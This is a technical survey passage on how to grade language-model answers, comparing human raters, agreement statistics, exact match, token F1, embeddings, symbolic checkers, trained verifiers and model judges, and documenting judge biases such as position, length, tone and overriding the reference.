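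Raw agreement alone can be just as misleading. A rater who accepts every answer unread will agree 95% of the time with a careful rater who accepts 95% of them. That is higher than the 92% in the table, but kappa is 0. Evaluators therefore need to report raw agreement, kappa and the share of answers each rater accepted.

The low kappa in the table also points to a gap in the data. Each rater rejected five answers, and they agreed on only one of those rejections. This is very little evidence that they can recognise a wrong answer, and marking more wrong answers would fix this.

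Published results show the same pattern. Yu and colleagues compared human verdicts with the majority vote of five model judges on 200 answers. The two verdicts agreed on 184 answers, again 92%, with a kappa of 0.80. Together, these figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 60%, which is what two markers would reach if each independently gave the more common verdict about 72% of the time.

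Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026) had three model judges rate the quality of each question in *ADAGE*, a set of proverb questions in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese. They attribute the low kappa between the judges to nearly all the questions passing, which explains part of the result. But the judges also gave scores from 1 to 5, and alpha ranged only from 0.00 to 0.39, even after adjustment for some judges being more generous than others. The judges mostly agreed that the questions were acceptable, but agreed much less on which ones were better.

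### Errors that raters share

Human raters get tired, misread guidelines and lose concentration. In an image-labelling dataset that Omar and colleagues used, the average annotator matched the original labels 94% of the time. Having two people rate each item catches many of these mistakes because they rarely make the same one.

Kappa does not reveal a bias that both raters share. If a confident tone, fluent prose or length makes a wrong answer more convincing to everyone, the raters will agree and it will be high. An evaluator can test for this by writing the same wrong answer in several styles, such as hedged and confident or brief and padded, and giving each version to different raters. If they accept the confident version more often, the tone has affected their marking. Showing raters the reference answer and asking them to underline the part of the reply that matches it should reduce the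 risk, because it gives them something definite to check.

### When both verdicts are reasonable

People can disagree about a verdict without anyone being wrong, because some tasks have no single correct response. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two ways this can happen. A task is ambiguous if it gives too little context to work out what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. For example, a question that asks "when" is ambiguous if it doesn't say whether the year is enough, and a rule that an answer must contain the "essential" information is vague.

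*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when raters have to choose one verdict even if more than one seems reasonable. This is called *forced choice*. The alternative is a *response set*, in which raters tick every verdict they consider reasonable.

Forcing raters to choose one verdict hides whether they also found another reasonable. Suppose 40% of raters think that only "correct" is a reasonable verdict on an answer, and 60% think that "correct" and "incorrect" are both reasonable. If a third of the raters who accept both choose "correct" when they have to pick, the result is 60% "correct" and 40% "incorrect". The result would be the same for a group in which 60% think the answer is clearly correct and 40% think it is clearly wrong.

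Guerdan and colleagues model the rating process as O = F(Eθ). θ holds the shares of raters who would choose each response set after careful thought, E holds the probabilities that inattention changes a rater's set, and F holds the probabilities of choosing each single verdict from a given set. O is the distribution of verdicts that the evaluator sees. They assume, as a simplification, that E and F are the same for all raters, although some people are more careful than others. Even under this assumption, O alone is not enough to recover θ.

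This can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. Suppose that, of 100 answers, 80 are clear and 20 could reasonably go either way. Human raters, forced to choose, reject all 20. Judge A judges all the clear answers correctly but accepts the 20 borderline ones, so it agrees with the humans on 80 answers. Judge B gets ten clear answers wrong but rejects the borderline ones, so it agrees on 90. Forced choice favours judge B, even though only judge B got any clear answers wrong. With response sets, judge A would score 100 and judge B 90.

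The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. Guerdan and colleagues' examples are qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness, which leave more room for opinion than short factual answers do. Where possible, evaluators of factual answers should make the question or the rule more precise. For cases that are still ambiguous, Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable.

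### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Suppose the judge's kappa with the human verdicts is 0.6. There is no agreed threshold for "good enough", and individual raters might do no better. Calderon and colleagues therefore compare the judge with each human rater directly. Their *alternative annotator test* needs at least three raters, and they recommend 50 to 100 answers. For verdicts in categories, such as "correct" and "incorrect", it works as follows:

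1. Leave out one rater, Ana. For each answer, find the share of the remaining raters who agree with the judge and the share who agree with Ana.
2. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than Ana's figure minus a margin, ε. The margin is an allowance for the judge being cheaper and faster.
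4. Repeat this for every rater, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose that, on 100 answers, the judge matches the other raters better than Ana does on 8, Ana does better on 12, and they tie on 80. Counting ties for both, the judge scores 0.88 and Ana scores 0.92. The judge doesn't win with ε at 0.1 (t = −1.3, p ≈ 0.09) but wins easily with ε at 0.2 (t = −3.6), so a judge can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces.

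Calderon and colleagues tried six older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some type of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

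Omar and colleagues, including the three researchers who introduced the original test, ran a revised version with 18 newer models and 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when they reasoned step by step, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. The higher figure is probably optimistic, because trying several prompts on the same data gives a model several chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, but no model passed on the other four.

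The revised version works without a record of who gave each verdict. It repeatedly draws three human verdicts per answer, swaps one for the judge's and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the distance between the human alpha and 1. For example, if the human alpha is 0.6, it must fall by less than 0.04. About 100 answers are often enough, though yes-or-no verdicts require more.

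### Objections to the test

The original test can be misleading when most verdicts are the same. In one dataset of summaries, human raters gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3 also gave mostly top scores and passed the test on consistency, although its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. Calderon and colleagues propose reweighting the data in such cases.

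The danger is greater when most answers are correct. Suppose three raters each reject five of 100 answers, including one that all three reject and four that no other rater rejects. A judge that accepts everything beats each rater on four answers, loses on one and ties on 95, so it passes even with ε at 0.1, although its specificity is zero. This judge would narrowly fail the revised test, because alpha would drop from 0.16 to 0.07 and the largest drop allowed is 0.08. Omar and colleagues also advise against using their test when human alpha is below 0.2, since a model that answers at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1.

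Weak raters are another problem because a judge can outperform them more easily. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could choose poor raters on purpose, and ask researchers to publish the raters' agreement and expertise. Pooling raters can also hide differences between groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the revised test against all raters together, but three of them failed against the Latinx raters alone.

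Neither test can detect errors that the judge and the raters share. If both accept confident wrong answers, the judge will pass. Both tests compare the judge with a typical rater, whose verdicts are less reliable than those that two people reached independently or a third person settled. An evaluator who needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, for instance to correct a benchmark score, has to compare the judge's verdicts with these more reliable verdicts.

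## Choosing a method of comparison

An evaluator with reliable human verdicts can test any automatic method against them and then use the cheapest one that is accurate enough. Li and colleagues timed several methods on 10,000 answers in 2024. Exact match took three seconds on an ordinary processor, a method that compares embeddings took five minutes on a graphics card, and GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120. Model judges have since become cheaper. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *xVerify* that GPT-4o marked 6,122 answers for $13.09, about a fifth of a cent each.

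### Comparing words

Before checking for an exact match, programs usually remove punctuation and words such as "the". Exact match is enough when the question allows only one wording, such as an option letter or "yes", but it works badly on free text. Li and colleagues read 63 cases in which people disagreed with the exact-match verdict. In about 90% of them, the program had rejected a correct answer, such as "Bergen county, New Jersey" when the reference was "Bergen".

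These rejections don't lower every system's score equally. Bulian and colleagues compared exact match with human verdicts on SQuAD, where each question has up to six reference answers. Luke scored 89.8% by exact match and 96.8% by human marking, while BiDAF, an older system, scored 71.6% and 83.3%. The gap was about 18 points by exact match but less than 14 by human marking.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference has r words, the candidate has c words and they share s, then

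F1 = 2s / (r + c).

If there are several references, the highest F1 score counts. Bulian and colleagues cite a question about the believed relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP", and a system answered "P is not equal to NP". Each has six words and they share five, so F1 is 10/12, or 0.83 (the published table gives 0.84), even though the answer is wrong. On another question, "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 against "50–140 cm", although both describe the same range.

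An evaluator has to pick a cut-off to turn an F1 score into a verdict. On Bulian's test pairs, a cut-off of 0.5 agreed with human verdicts 76% of the time, and one tuned on the training data agreed 83% of the time. But no cut-off can classify both examples above correctly, because the wrong answer scores higher than the right one. F1 also penalises long answers. A correct 20-word sentence containing a one-word reference scores 2/21, or about 0.1. F1 is therefore suitable only for systems that copy short phrases from a passage, and even then mainly for rough comparisons during development.

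### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. BERTScore, a common method, pairs each word in one answer with the word in the other whose embedding is closest, and averages the similarities. It can give a high score to a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference answer.

Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences. Li and colleagues found that embedding methods gave high similarity to pairs such as "left" and "right" or "king" and "queen", especially when the answers were short. On Bulian's test pairs, BERTScore with a tuned cut-off agreed with people only 71% of the time, 12 points less than token F1. Embeddings can help find similar answers, but similarity is poor evidence that an answer is correct.

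### Checking mathematics with algebra

For mathematical answers, a program such as the widely used free library *Math-Verify* can test whether two expressions are equal. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a typical setup. The program first tidies up the spacing and compares the two strings. If they differ, Math-Verify extracts the mathematical expressions, converts them to a form the algebra package SymPy can handle, and uses it to check whether they are equal. It can therefore match 1/√2 with √2/2, which are equal but written differently.

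Symbolic checkers rarely accept a wrong answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three of them on answers from a reasoning model, and more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But on a harder dataset, they accepted only 78% of the correct answers. As with exact match, only the rejections need to go to a model judge.

The program wrongly rejects many answers for reasons unrelated to algebra, such as failing to find the final answer in a long reply or to match "one hundred" with 100. When Chen and colleagues tested Math-Verify on a mix of benchmarks, it correctly judged 88% of the maths answers but only 53% of short text answers, which it was not built for.

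Checking for algebraic equivalence can also be too lenient. If the question asks for a simplified expression, an unsimplified one equals the reference but doesn't answer the question. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore rejects equivalent formulas in such cases. Whether rounding is acceptable also depends on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) notes that 1 + 3.14 is wrong for 1 + π in an exact problem but may be fine in an applied one, so the evaluator has to set the tolerance for each question.

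### Small trained matchers

Bulian and colleagues used their human ratings to train BEM, a classifier based on the small language model BERT. It takes the question, the reference and the candidate, and predicts whether raters would call the candidate equivalent to the reference. It agreed with human verdicts on about 90% of the test pairs, compared with 83% for tuned token F1. On answers from one system, accuracy was 89.3% without the question and 90.7% with it. Adding the passage reduced accuracy to 89.5%, perhaps because only 2–3% of examples needed the passage and the extra text was distracting.

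BEM learned from short phrases copied from Wikipedia, where extra detail was usually true. In a small experiment with models that write their own answers, BEM generally accepted more specific answers, which could include invented details.

PEDANTS, the classifier by Li and colleagues, is smaller still, at 5 megabytes, and marks 10,000 answers in a minute without a graphics card. It first predicts the type of question, such as "who" or "when", and which of the seven quiz rules applies. It then combines these predictions with the words in the answers and how much they overlap, so pairs with the same overlap can get different verdicts. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" both have an F1 of 0.5, but the rules accept the first as an alias and reject the second as an incomplete date. The drawback is a limited vocabulary. If "chilly" or "cold" is missing from it, PEDANTS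 can't tell the words are related and falls back on word overlap.

An entailment classifier needs no training on marked answers. In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) used one to check entailment in one direction only, from the candidate to the reference. They also tried adding a check for whether the reference appears word for word in the candidate, and fitted weights to combine the two signals.

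They tested these methods on 3,000 long-winded answers by five models to questions from five datasets, with human verdicts decided by majority vote. Their published figures imply that about 73% of the answers were correct, and also make it possible to work out each method's sensitivity and specificity:

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 29% | 0.02 | 1.00 |
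| BERTScore | 49% | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 56% | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| BEM | 82% | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Entailment classifier | 84% | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 84% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Entailment plus word-for-word match | 85% | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Token F1 rejected almost every correct answer because the replies were long. BEM's accuracy was close to GPT-4o's, but it accepted about a third of the wrong answers, while GPT-4o accepted about an eighth. Language models can also be poor judges. The Llama judge had a Youden's J of about 0, so its verdicts carried almost no information about which answers were correct.

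*Revisiting NLI* reports an accuracy of 89.9% for the combined method in its abstract but 84.5% in its results table. Either way, a small entailment classifier did about as well as GPT-4o on these factual questions. The test included no mathematics, and Balamurali and Cheng note that their method misses partly correct answers and answers with several steps.

### Trained verifiers

A trained verifier is a language model trained further on thousands of marked answers, usually to output only a verdict. One such verifier, xVerify, comes in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It reads the whole reply, finds the final answer among the intermediate steps, and compares it with the reference. Chen and colleagues trained it on 43,204 answers labelled by GPT-4o, with people checking the difficult ones. On benchmarks it had not trained on, the smallest version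 was right 95.5% of the time and GPT-4o 96.2%. The gap was wider on mathematics, where the smallest version was right 92% of the time and GPT-4o 95%.

Most answers are easy to mark, so high averages can hide weaknesses. Liu and colleagues built a harder test called VerifierBench. They collected more than 1.3 million answers from over 50 models and discarded those on which three small judges agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then marked the rest several times with different prompts, and people labelled the answers on which its verdicts still conflicted. The final test set came mainly from these disputed answers. It produced much lower accuracies:

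| Judge | All subjects | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 67% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 69% | 81% |
| xVerify-8B | 81% | 64% | 86% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 85% | 76% | 88% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 91% | 84% | 95% |

Answers that are sequences were especially hard to judge, because the judge has to compare them item by item. Liu and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter verifier with other models, none of which scored above 40 out of 100 on these answers, using a measure that penalizes both missed and false matches.

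The table somewhat overstates CompassVerifier's advantage, because its training answers came from the same collection as the test and the general models had to give a verdict without reasoning first. On VerifyBench-Hard, a test by other researchers, CompassVerifier-32B led xVerify-8B by 6.5 points, compared with 10 in the table. VerifierBench also leaves out proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with an unclear tolerance, so its scores don't measure how well a model judges those.

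Trained verifiers can depend heavily on their prompt. When Liu and colleagues switched to the prompt supplied with VerifyBench, CompassVerifier-32B lost three points and xVerify failed to follow the instructions at all. An evaluator should use the prompt the verifier was trained with.

Language models are also weak at arithmetic, which they may need to compare two matrices with hundreds of entries or to put the value of a physical constant into a formula. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier to run Python code or a unit converter when needed. It was right on 91.9% of VerifyBench-Hard, against 88.7% for OpenAI's much more general o3, and used less than half as many tokens per verdict. A larger judge may not solve the problem, as *SCI-Verifier* (2025) found that larger models did not consistently do better on equivalent scientific answers.

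The newest comparison, from August 2026, is by Zhao and colleagues. They looked for recurring errors in a judge's verdicts, wrote rules to fix them, and kept a code rule only if it caused no new errors on 5,000 practice examples. One rule accepts "6.79" for "6.79 Nm" if the question already asks for newton metres. Each rule returns "correct", "incorrect" or no verdict, and answers without a verdict go to GPT-5.4-Mini. These are the average accuracies on four test sets:

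| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 57% |
| Math-Verify | 66% |
| xVerify-8B | 84% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 89% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with a standard prompt | 91% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with AutoVerifier's prompt and code rules | 93% |

A small general model with an ordinary prompt now does slightly better than the best specialised verifier of a year earlier. The remaining advantage of trained verifiers is their lower cost, since anyone can run them on their own hardware and many need only one token per verdict. The saving matters most when a verifier marks millions of answers during training. The code rules also save money because they settled 32% of the answers without calling the model.

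The best methods may be close to the limit of what these tests can measure. Zhao and colleagues read 80 answers on which their system still disagreed with the labels, and attributed 53 of the disagreements to annotation problems or ambiguity. A lead of one or two points among the top methods is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

### Judges with and without a reference

The main evidence for giving a general model the reference answer comes from a mid-2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, who compared answer matching with reference-free judging and several forms of multiple choice. They used Scott's pi to measure agreement.

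The first test used difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions that also has a multiple-choice version. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and Math-Verify's verdicts served as the ground truth.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
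| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice by likelihood of each option | 0.07 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model given the reference answer agreed with the true verdicts far better than a 671-billion-parameter model without it. For example, one question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands reversibly at constant temperature, and the reference answer is 0 J/K. Gemma 3 answered 2.89 J/K, which is the change for the gas alone. A judge with the reference only has to compare 2.89 with 0, while a judge without it has to account for the surroundings being part of the total.

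Standard multiple choice agreed poorly because it gave credit for questions that the model could not answer without the options. These cases made up 85% of the method's errors. Judging each option separately gave the model a score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but often gave credit for different questions.

Chandak and colleagues needed human verdicts on answers in ordinary language. They used MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. They removed the multiple-choice options and collected answers from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. Each model answered a different set of 200 MMLU-Pro questions, for a total of 800 responses, and all four answered every GPQA-Diamond question, for a total of 792.

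Two of the researchers independently compared each response with the reference, allowing numbers to differ by up to 1%. They also rated whether the question was specific enough to answer without the answer options, and whether it had only one right answer. The final comparison used the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both considered suitable.

Judges with the reference answer did almost as well as a second human. Even Qwen3-4B came close, and larger models such as Llama 4 Scout were within the range of human disagreement. Judges without the reference did much worse, and over 80% of the errors by DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini came from accepting wrong answers. Reference-free judging therefore tends to inflate scores. Chandak and colleagues also cite Krumdick and colleagues (2025), who found that a reference gave small judges the same advantage on business and finance questions.

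### What changed on the leaderboards

Chandak and colleagues scored 17 models with both multiple choice and answer matching. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked higher under answer matching, while models such as R1-Distill Llama 70B and WizardLM 2 ranked lower. Some of these changes were statistically significant. Switching between matchers (DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B) produced no significant changes, and the matchers showed no sign of favouring their own answers.

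Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by over 20 points without the options, and the best models scored about 60%. Guessing explains perhaps half of a 20-point drop, because with four options, a model that can produce 60% of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest would score 70%. The remainder of the drop could come from models ruling out options or using clues in their wording.

Even with the extra judging step, answer matching cost no more in total than multiple choice when DeepSeek V3 was the judge, and it could cost less with Llama 4 Scout. Models wrote longer replies to multiple-choice questions, because they often solved the problem first and then went through the options if none matched their answer.

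### Where the result may not hold

The comparison favours judges that see the reference, because Math-Verify and the human markers also compared answers with it. If a reference was wrong, accepting the correct answer would have counted against a reference-free judge. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the references come from widely used benchmarks, but the true gap could be smaller than the measured one.

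The filtering further limits where the result applies. An automatic filter first cut MMLU-Pro from about 12,000 questions to 5,500, and the human markers then kept 493 of the 800 they reviewed. At that rate, only about 28% of the original questions would remain. Filtering removed 36% of GPQA-Diamond. Law, history and psychology questions were more likely to be removed than questions with numerical answers. The high agreement therefore applies to specific questions with one right answer, most of them scientific. An evaluator who removes the options from a multiple-choice test without filtering the questions can't expect the same agreement.

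GPT-4.1's 67% on VerifierBench mathematics is well below the near-perfect agreement on MATH because VerifierBench deliberately keeps the disputed answers, which are a small part of a normal benchmark. A judge that is right on 67% of the hardest 5% of answers and on 99% of the others has an overall accuracy of about 97%. The hard cases can still affect how two generators rank if one produces many more unusual answers than the other.

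Chandak and colleagues also did not test what happens when someone tries to fool the judge, for example with a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest publishing multiple-choice scores as well, so that a model that does well only under answer matching will look suspicious.

Some answers are easier to check directly than to match with a reference, such as the drawing of a network with a loop in the earlier example, or code, which a program can run against tests. A reference is useful when the answer is hard to work out but easy to recognise.

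Proofs are difficult either way, because two valid proofs of the same theorem may have nothing in common. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested how well recent models judge whether a proof is valid:

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 79% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% |

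Two of these models accepted more than half of the invalid proofs, so some newer models still tend to accept wrong answers. The gap that Chandak and colleagues measured in 2025 should shrink on ordinary questions as judges learn to answer more of them correctly. It will probably last longest on the hardest benchmarks, where the judge often can't solve the question either.

### Choosing by type of answer

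The best method depends mostly on what a correct answer looks like. In most cases, a method that takes little compute can identify the clear matches, and a model judge can assess the rest.

| Type of answer | Start with | For answers this doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter, yes or no | Exact match on the final choice | Model judge with the reference |
| Name, date or short phrase | Exact match | Model judge with the reference |
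| Number or formula | Symbolic checker with a tolerance set for the question | Model judge with the reference and a code tool |
| Quantity with a unit | Unit conversion in code, then a numerical comparison | Model judge with the reference and a code tool |
| List or sequence | Item-by-item comparison in code | Model judge tested on this type of answer |
| Sentence or paragraph with a factual answer | Model judge with the reference, or an entailment classifier if money is short | Human marker |
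| Any of several right answers | Model judge with a list of all known right answers | Model judge with retrieved facts, or a human marker |
| Code or another output with a testable property | Program that tests the property | Human marker |
| Proof | Proof checker, if the proof is in a formal language | Expert, with a model judge to find likely errors |

When the table indicates a model judge, a small, recent general model that is given the reference answer is a good first choice. The evaluator should run it on the human-marked answers and calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each type of answer. If the judge fails on calculations, giving it a code tool is more likely to help than switching to a larger model. If it is accurate but too expensive for the number of answers, the evaluator should next test a trained verifier on the same human-marked answers.

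## Setting up a model judge and limiting its bias for style and source

After picking a model judge, an evaluator still has to decide what to show it, how to word the marking rule and what form the verdict will take. These choices affect how many mistakes the judge makes and which answers benefit from those mistakes. Much of the evidence on biased judges comes from pairwise or reference-free judging, and some of those biases are small or absent in answer matching.

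### The reference and other evidence

The reference answer is the most important thing to show the judge, because judges tend to be lenient without one. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models were better at recognising correct answers than incorrect ones. It tested a partial remedy, in which the judge answers the question first and uses its own answer as the reference. Judges that answered correctly became much better at rejecting wrong answers, but those that were confidently wrong tended to reject correct ones. The remedy therefore only suits questions that the judge can usually answer correctly.

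A judge given only an incomplete reference can be too strict. To reduce this problem, Feng and colleagues developed FactForm, which also gives the judge a short note of facts from Wikipedia. A model writes the search queries from the question alone, so a wrong candidate answer can't steer the search towards evidence that seems to support it. The judge accepts an answer that matches the reference unless the answer also contains a material error. If the answer doesn't match, the judge checks it against the note.

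Under FactForm, correct answers lost 8% of their marks on average, compared with 20% under a yes-or-no judge that saw only the references. However, wrong answers received 7% of the marks under FactForm and 3% under the yes-or-no judge. The human labels in this test recorded whether an answer was factually right, which favours a judge with access to facts. An evaluator who only wants to know whether answers match the reference would gain less from FactForm.

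### The whole reply or only the final answer

A judge that reads the whole reply also sees its length and tone. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) sampled 100 errors from each of several judges that had the reference answer and found that the judges sometimes overrated long, fluent answers and undervalued short correct ones. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so it shows that a preference for length can persist in answer matching but not how large that preference is.

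*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether padding an answer or offering several answers could fool a judge that sees the reference answer. Both tactics mostly lowered the marks. Part of the drop may be deserved, since a reply that never settles on one answer is worse. The choice of judge mattered more than either tactic. One small model, Gemma-2-2B, was far too lenient and accepted every answer in some groups.

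Length is a bigger problem in pairwise judging, where models often prefer the longer of two answers with similar content. The AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by pairwise wins, adjusts its win rates for length.

A confident tone also matters mainly in pairwise judging. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, had GPT-4o-mini judge 5,120 short answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Half the answers were assertive and half included a hedge such as "I think" or "probably". The judge always saw the reference. When it marked one answer at a time, it was right on 99.8% of the answers in both styles.

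The result changed when the judge compared two correct answers that differed only in style. It could call a tie, but it chose the assertive answer in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and called a tie in the other four. When the hedged answer was right and the assertive one was wrong, it chose the hedged answer in 1,277 of 1,280 pairs. Tone therefore decided between equally correct answers but almost never outweighed correctness. The pairwise format must have caused the preference, since the judge had the reference in both formats.

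Datta and Baitalik's first small pilot had suggested a large bias in pointwise judging too. The judge accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. At least part of the gap came from unnatural Hindi phrasing in the hedged answers, and the gap disappeared once they rewrote the templates. The final result still comes from one judge and very simple answers, and an earlier benchmark, EMBER, found a penalty for hedging in both formats. If a generator hedges often, the evaluator should separately measure how many correct hedged answers the judge accepts.

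Extracting the final answer before judging removes padding and tone, but it can also remove a reason to fail the answer. If a model replies "the FBI, although it may have been the CIA", extraction might keep only "the FBI". If the grading rules penalise extra claims or multiple answers, the evaluator has to give the judge the whole reply.

### The order of two answers

Pairwise judges can also favour an answer because of its position. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used models from four families with downloadable weights (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) to answer 194 open-ended prompts and to judge the answers. Every family judged every pair of answers in both orders. The first answer won 77.8% of the time, and swapping the order reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs.

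Random inconsistency can't explain a reversal rate that high. Suppose a judge picks answer A with probability p, whatever the order. The chance that its two verdicts conflict is

2p(1 − p),

which is never more than 50%. The Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, so it must have been following position much of the time.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This cancels the advantage of coming first, but it doubles the number of judgments and discards any real preference the judge had on the tied pairs. With these judges, more than half of the comparisons would become ties. Newer models may do better. The panel in this study was weak in other ways too. It agreed with the human consensus only 57% of the time, compared with 42% for always giving the most common verdict.

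Pointwise judging avoids this bias because there is no second candidate, but the prompt still has to list the reference and the candidate in some order. An evaluator can test whether that order matters by swapping the two labelled answers and re-marking the same sample.

### Two grading prompts compared

FrontierScience's olympiad problems and CorpusQA, a benchmark of questions about very large document collections, are both graded by answer matching, but their judge prompts differ in almost every clause. Wang and colleagues use GPT-5 at high reasoning effort as the FrontierScience judge, and *CorpusQA* uses DeepSeek-V3.

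| Clause | FrontierScience, olympiad | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Grade an attempted answer against a reference answer | Decide whether "Answer 1" and "Answer 2" are equivalent |
| Which answer is the reference | Labelled | Not labelled (the candidate comes first) |
| Solving the problem | No explicit ban | Forbidden |
| Strictness | "strictly, but fairly" | No instruction |
| Equivalent forms | Algebraic forms, names of compounds, units | Any form or notation with the same value or meaning |
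| Rounding | Accepts 6.69 for 6.7 | No rule |
| Incomplete answers | Must be complete | No rule |
| Before the verdict | Step-by-step reasoning | An explanation |
| Verdict | The word "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT" after a fixed label, on the last line | YES or NO in double square brackets |

Labelling the reference shows the judge which answer to grade against. CorpusQA doesn't label the answers, so its judge can only check whether the two are the same. This works because CorpusQA's answers are numbers, percentages, short phrases and lists. With free-text answers, the judge would have no guidance on how to grade a candidate that adds a correct detail missing from the reference.

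CorpusQA's judge prompt also doesn't need a rounding rule, because the instructions to the generator already require two decimal places. An evaluator who copies the judge prompt but not those instructions has no safeguard against rounding differences. The prompt is weaker on lists, because it leaves the judge to work out from the question whether order matters. Some CorpusQA questions ask for a ranking, where it does, and others ask for all the companies that meet a condition, where it doesn't.

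FrontierScience's rounding rule covers numbers "within 1 decimal place rounding" of the reference. It clearly matches 6.69 with 6.7, but taken literally it would also match 0.01 with 0.04, because both round to 0.0. A tolerance in significant figures or as a percentage avoids the problem. The instruction to grade strictly but fairly is even less useful, because it doesn't settle any particular case. An example of a borderline answer with its verdict would help more.

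### When the judge disagrees with the reference

FrontierScience's second prompt, for research problems, instructs the judge to follow the rubric even if it thinks the rubric is wrong. Judges often need that instruction. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 Gemini 2.5 Flash verdicts. In the only error, the judge ignored the reference and relied on its own knowledge. Badshah and Sajjad describe a worse case, in which the candidate and the reference both named Hermann Müller as the German foreign minister who signed the Treaty of Versailles. Mistral 7B rejected the answer and claimed the minister was Gustav Stresemann.

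Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing references with wrong ones. For example, the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon could be replaced with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, as a plausible swap, or with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, as a random one. The judge then graded two answers against the new reference, one matching the original reference and one matching the new one. A judge that followed its instructions would get both right, one that ignored the reference would get both wrong, and one that rejected everything would get one right.

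The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on NQ-Open and on a set of school science questions, SciQ.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 13 | 49 | 22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33 | 4 | 60 | 13 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29 | 6 | 49 | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 7 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

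Llama's accuracy on SciQ with random swaps was 36%, worse than if it had rejected every answer. It must have accepted at least 28% of the answers that contradicted the reference.

The judges' own beliefs explain most of the fall in accuracy, which almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues swapped in a reference that the judge believed. The fall was larger for famous people than for obscure ones, and smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is probably less sure about.

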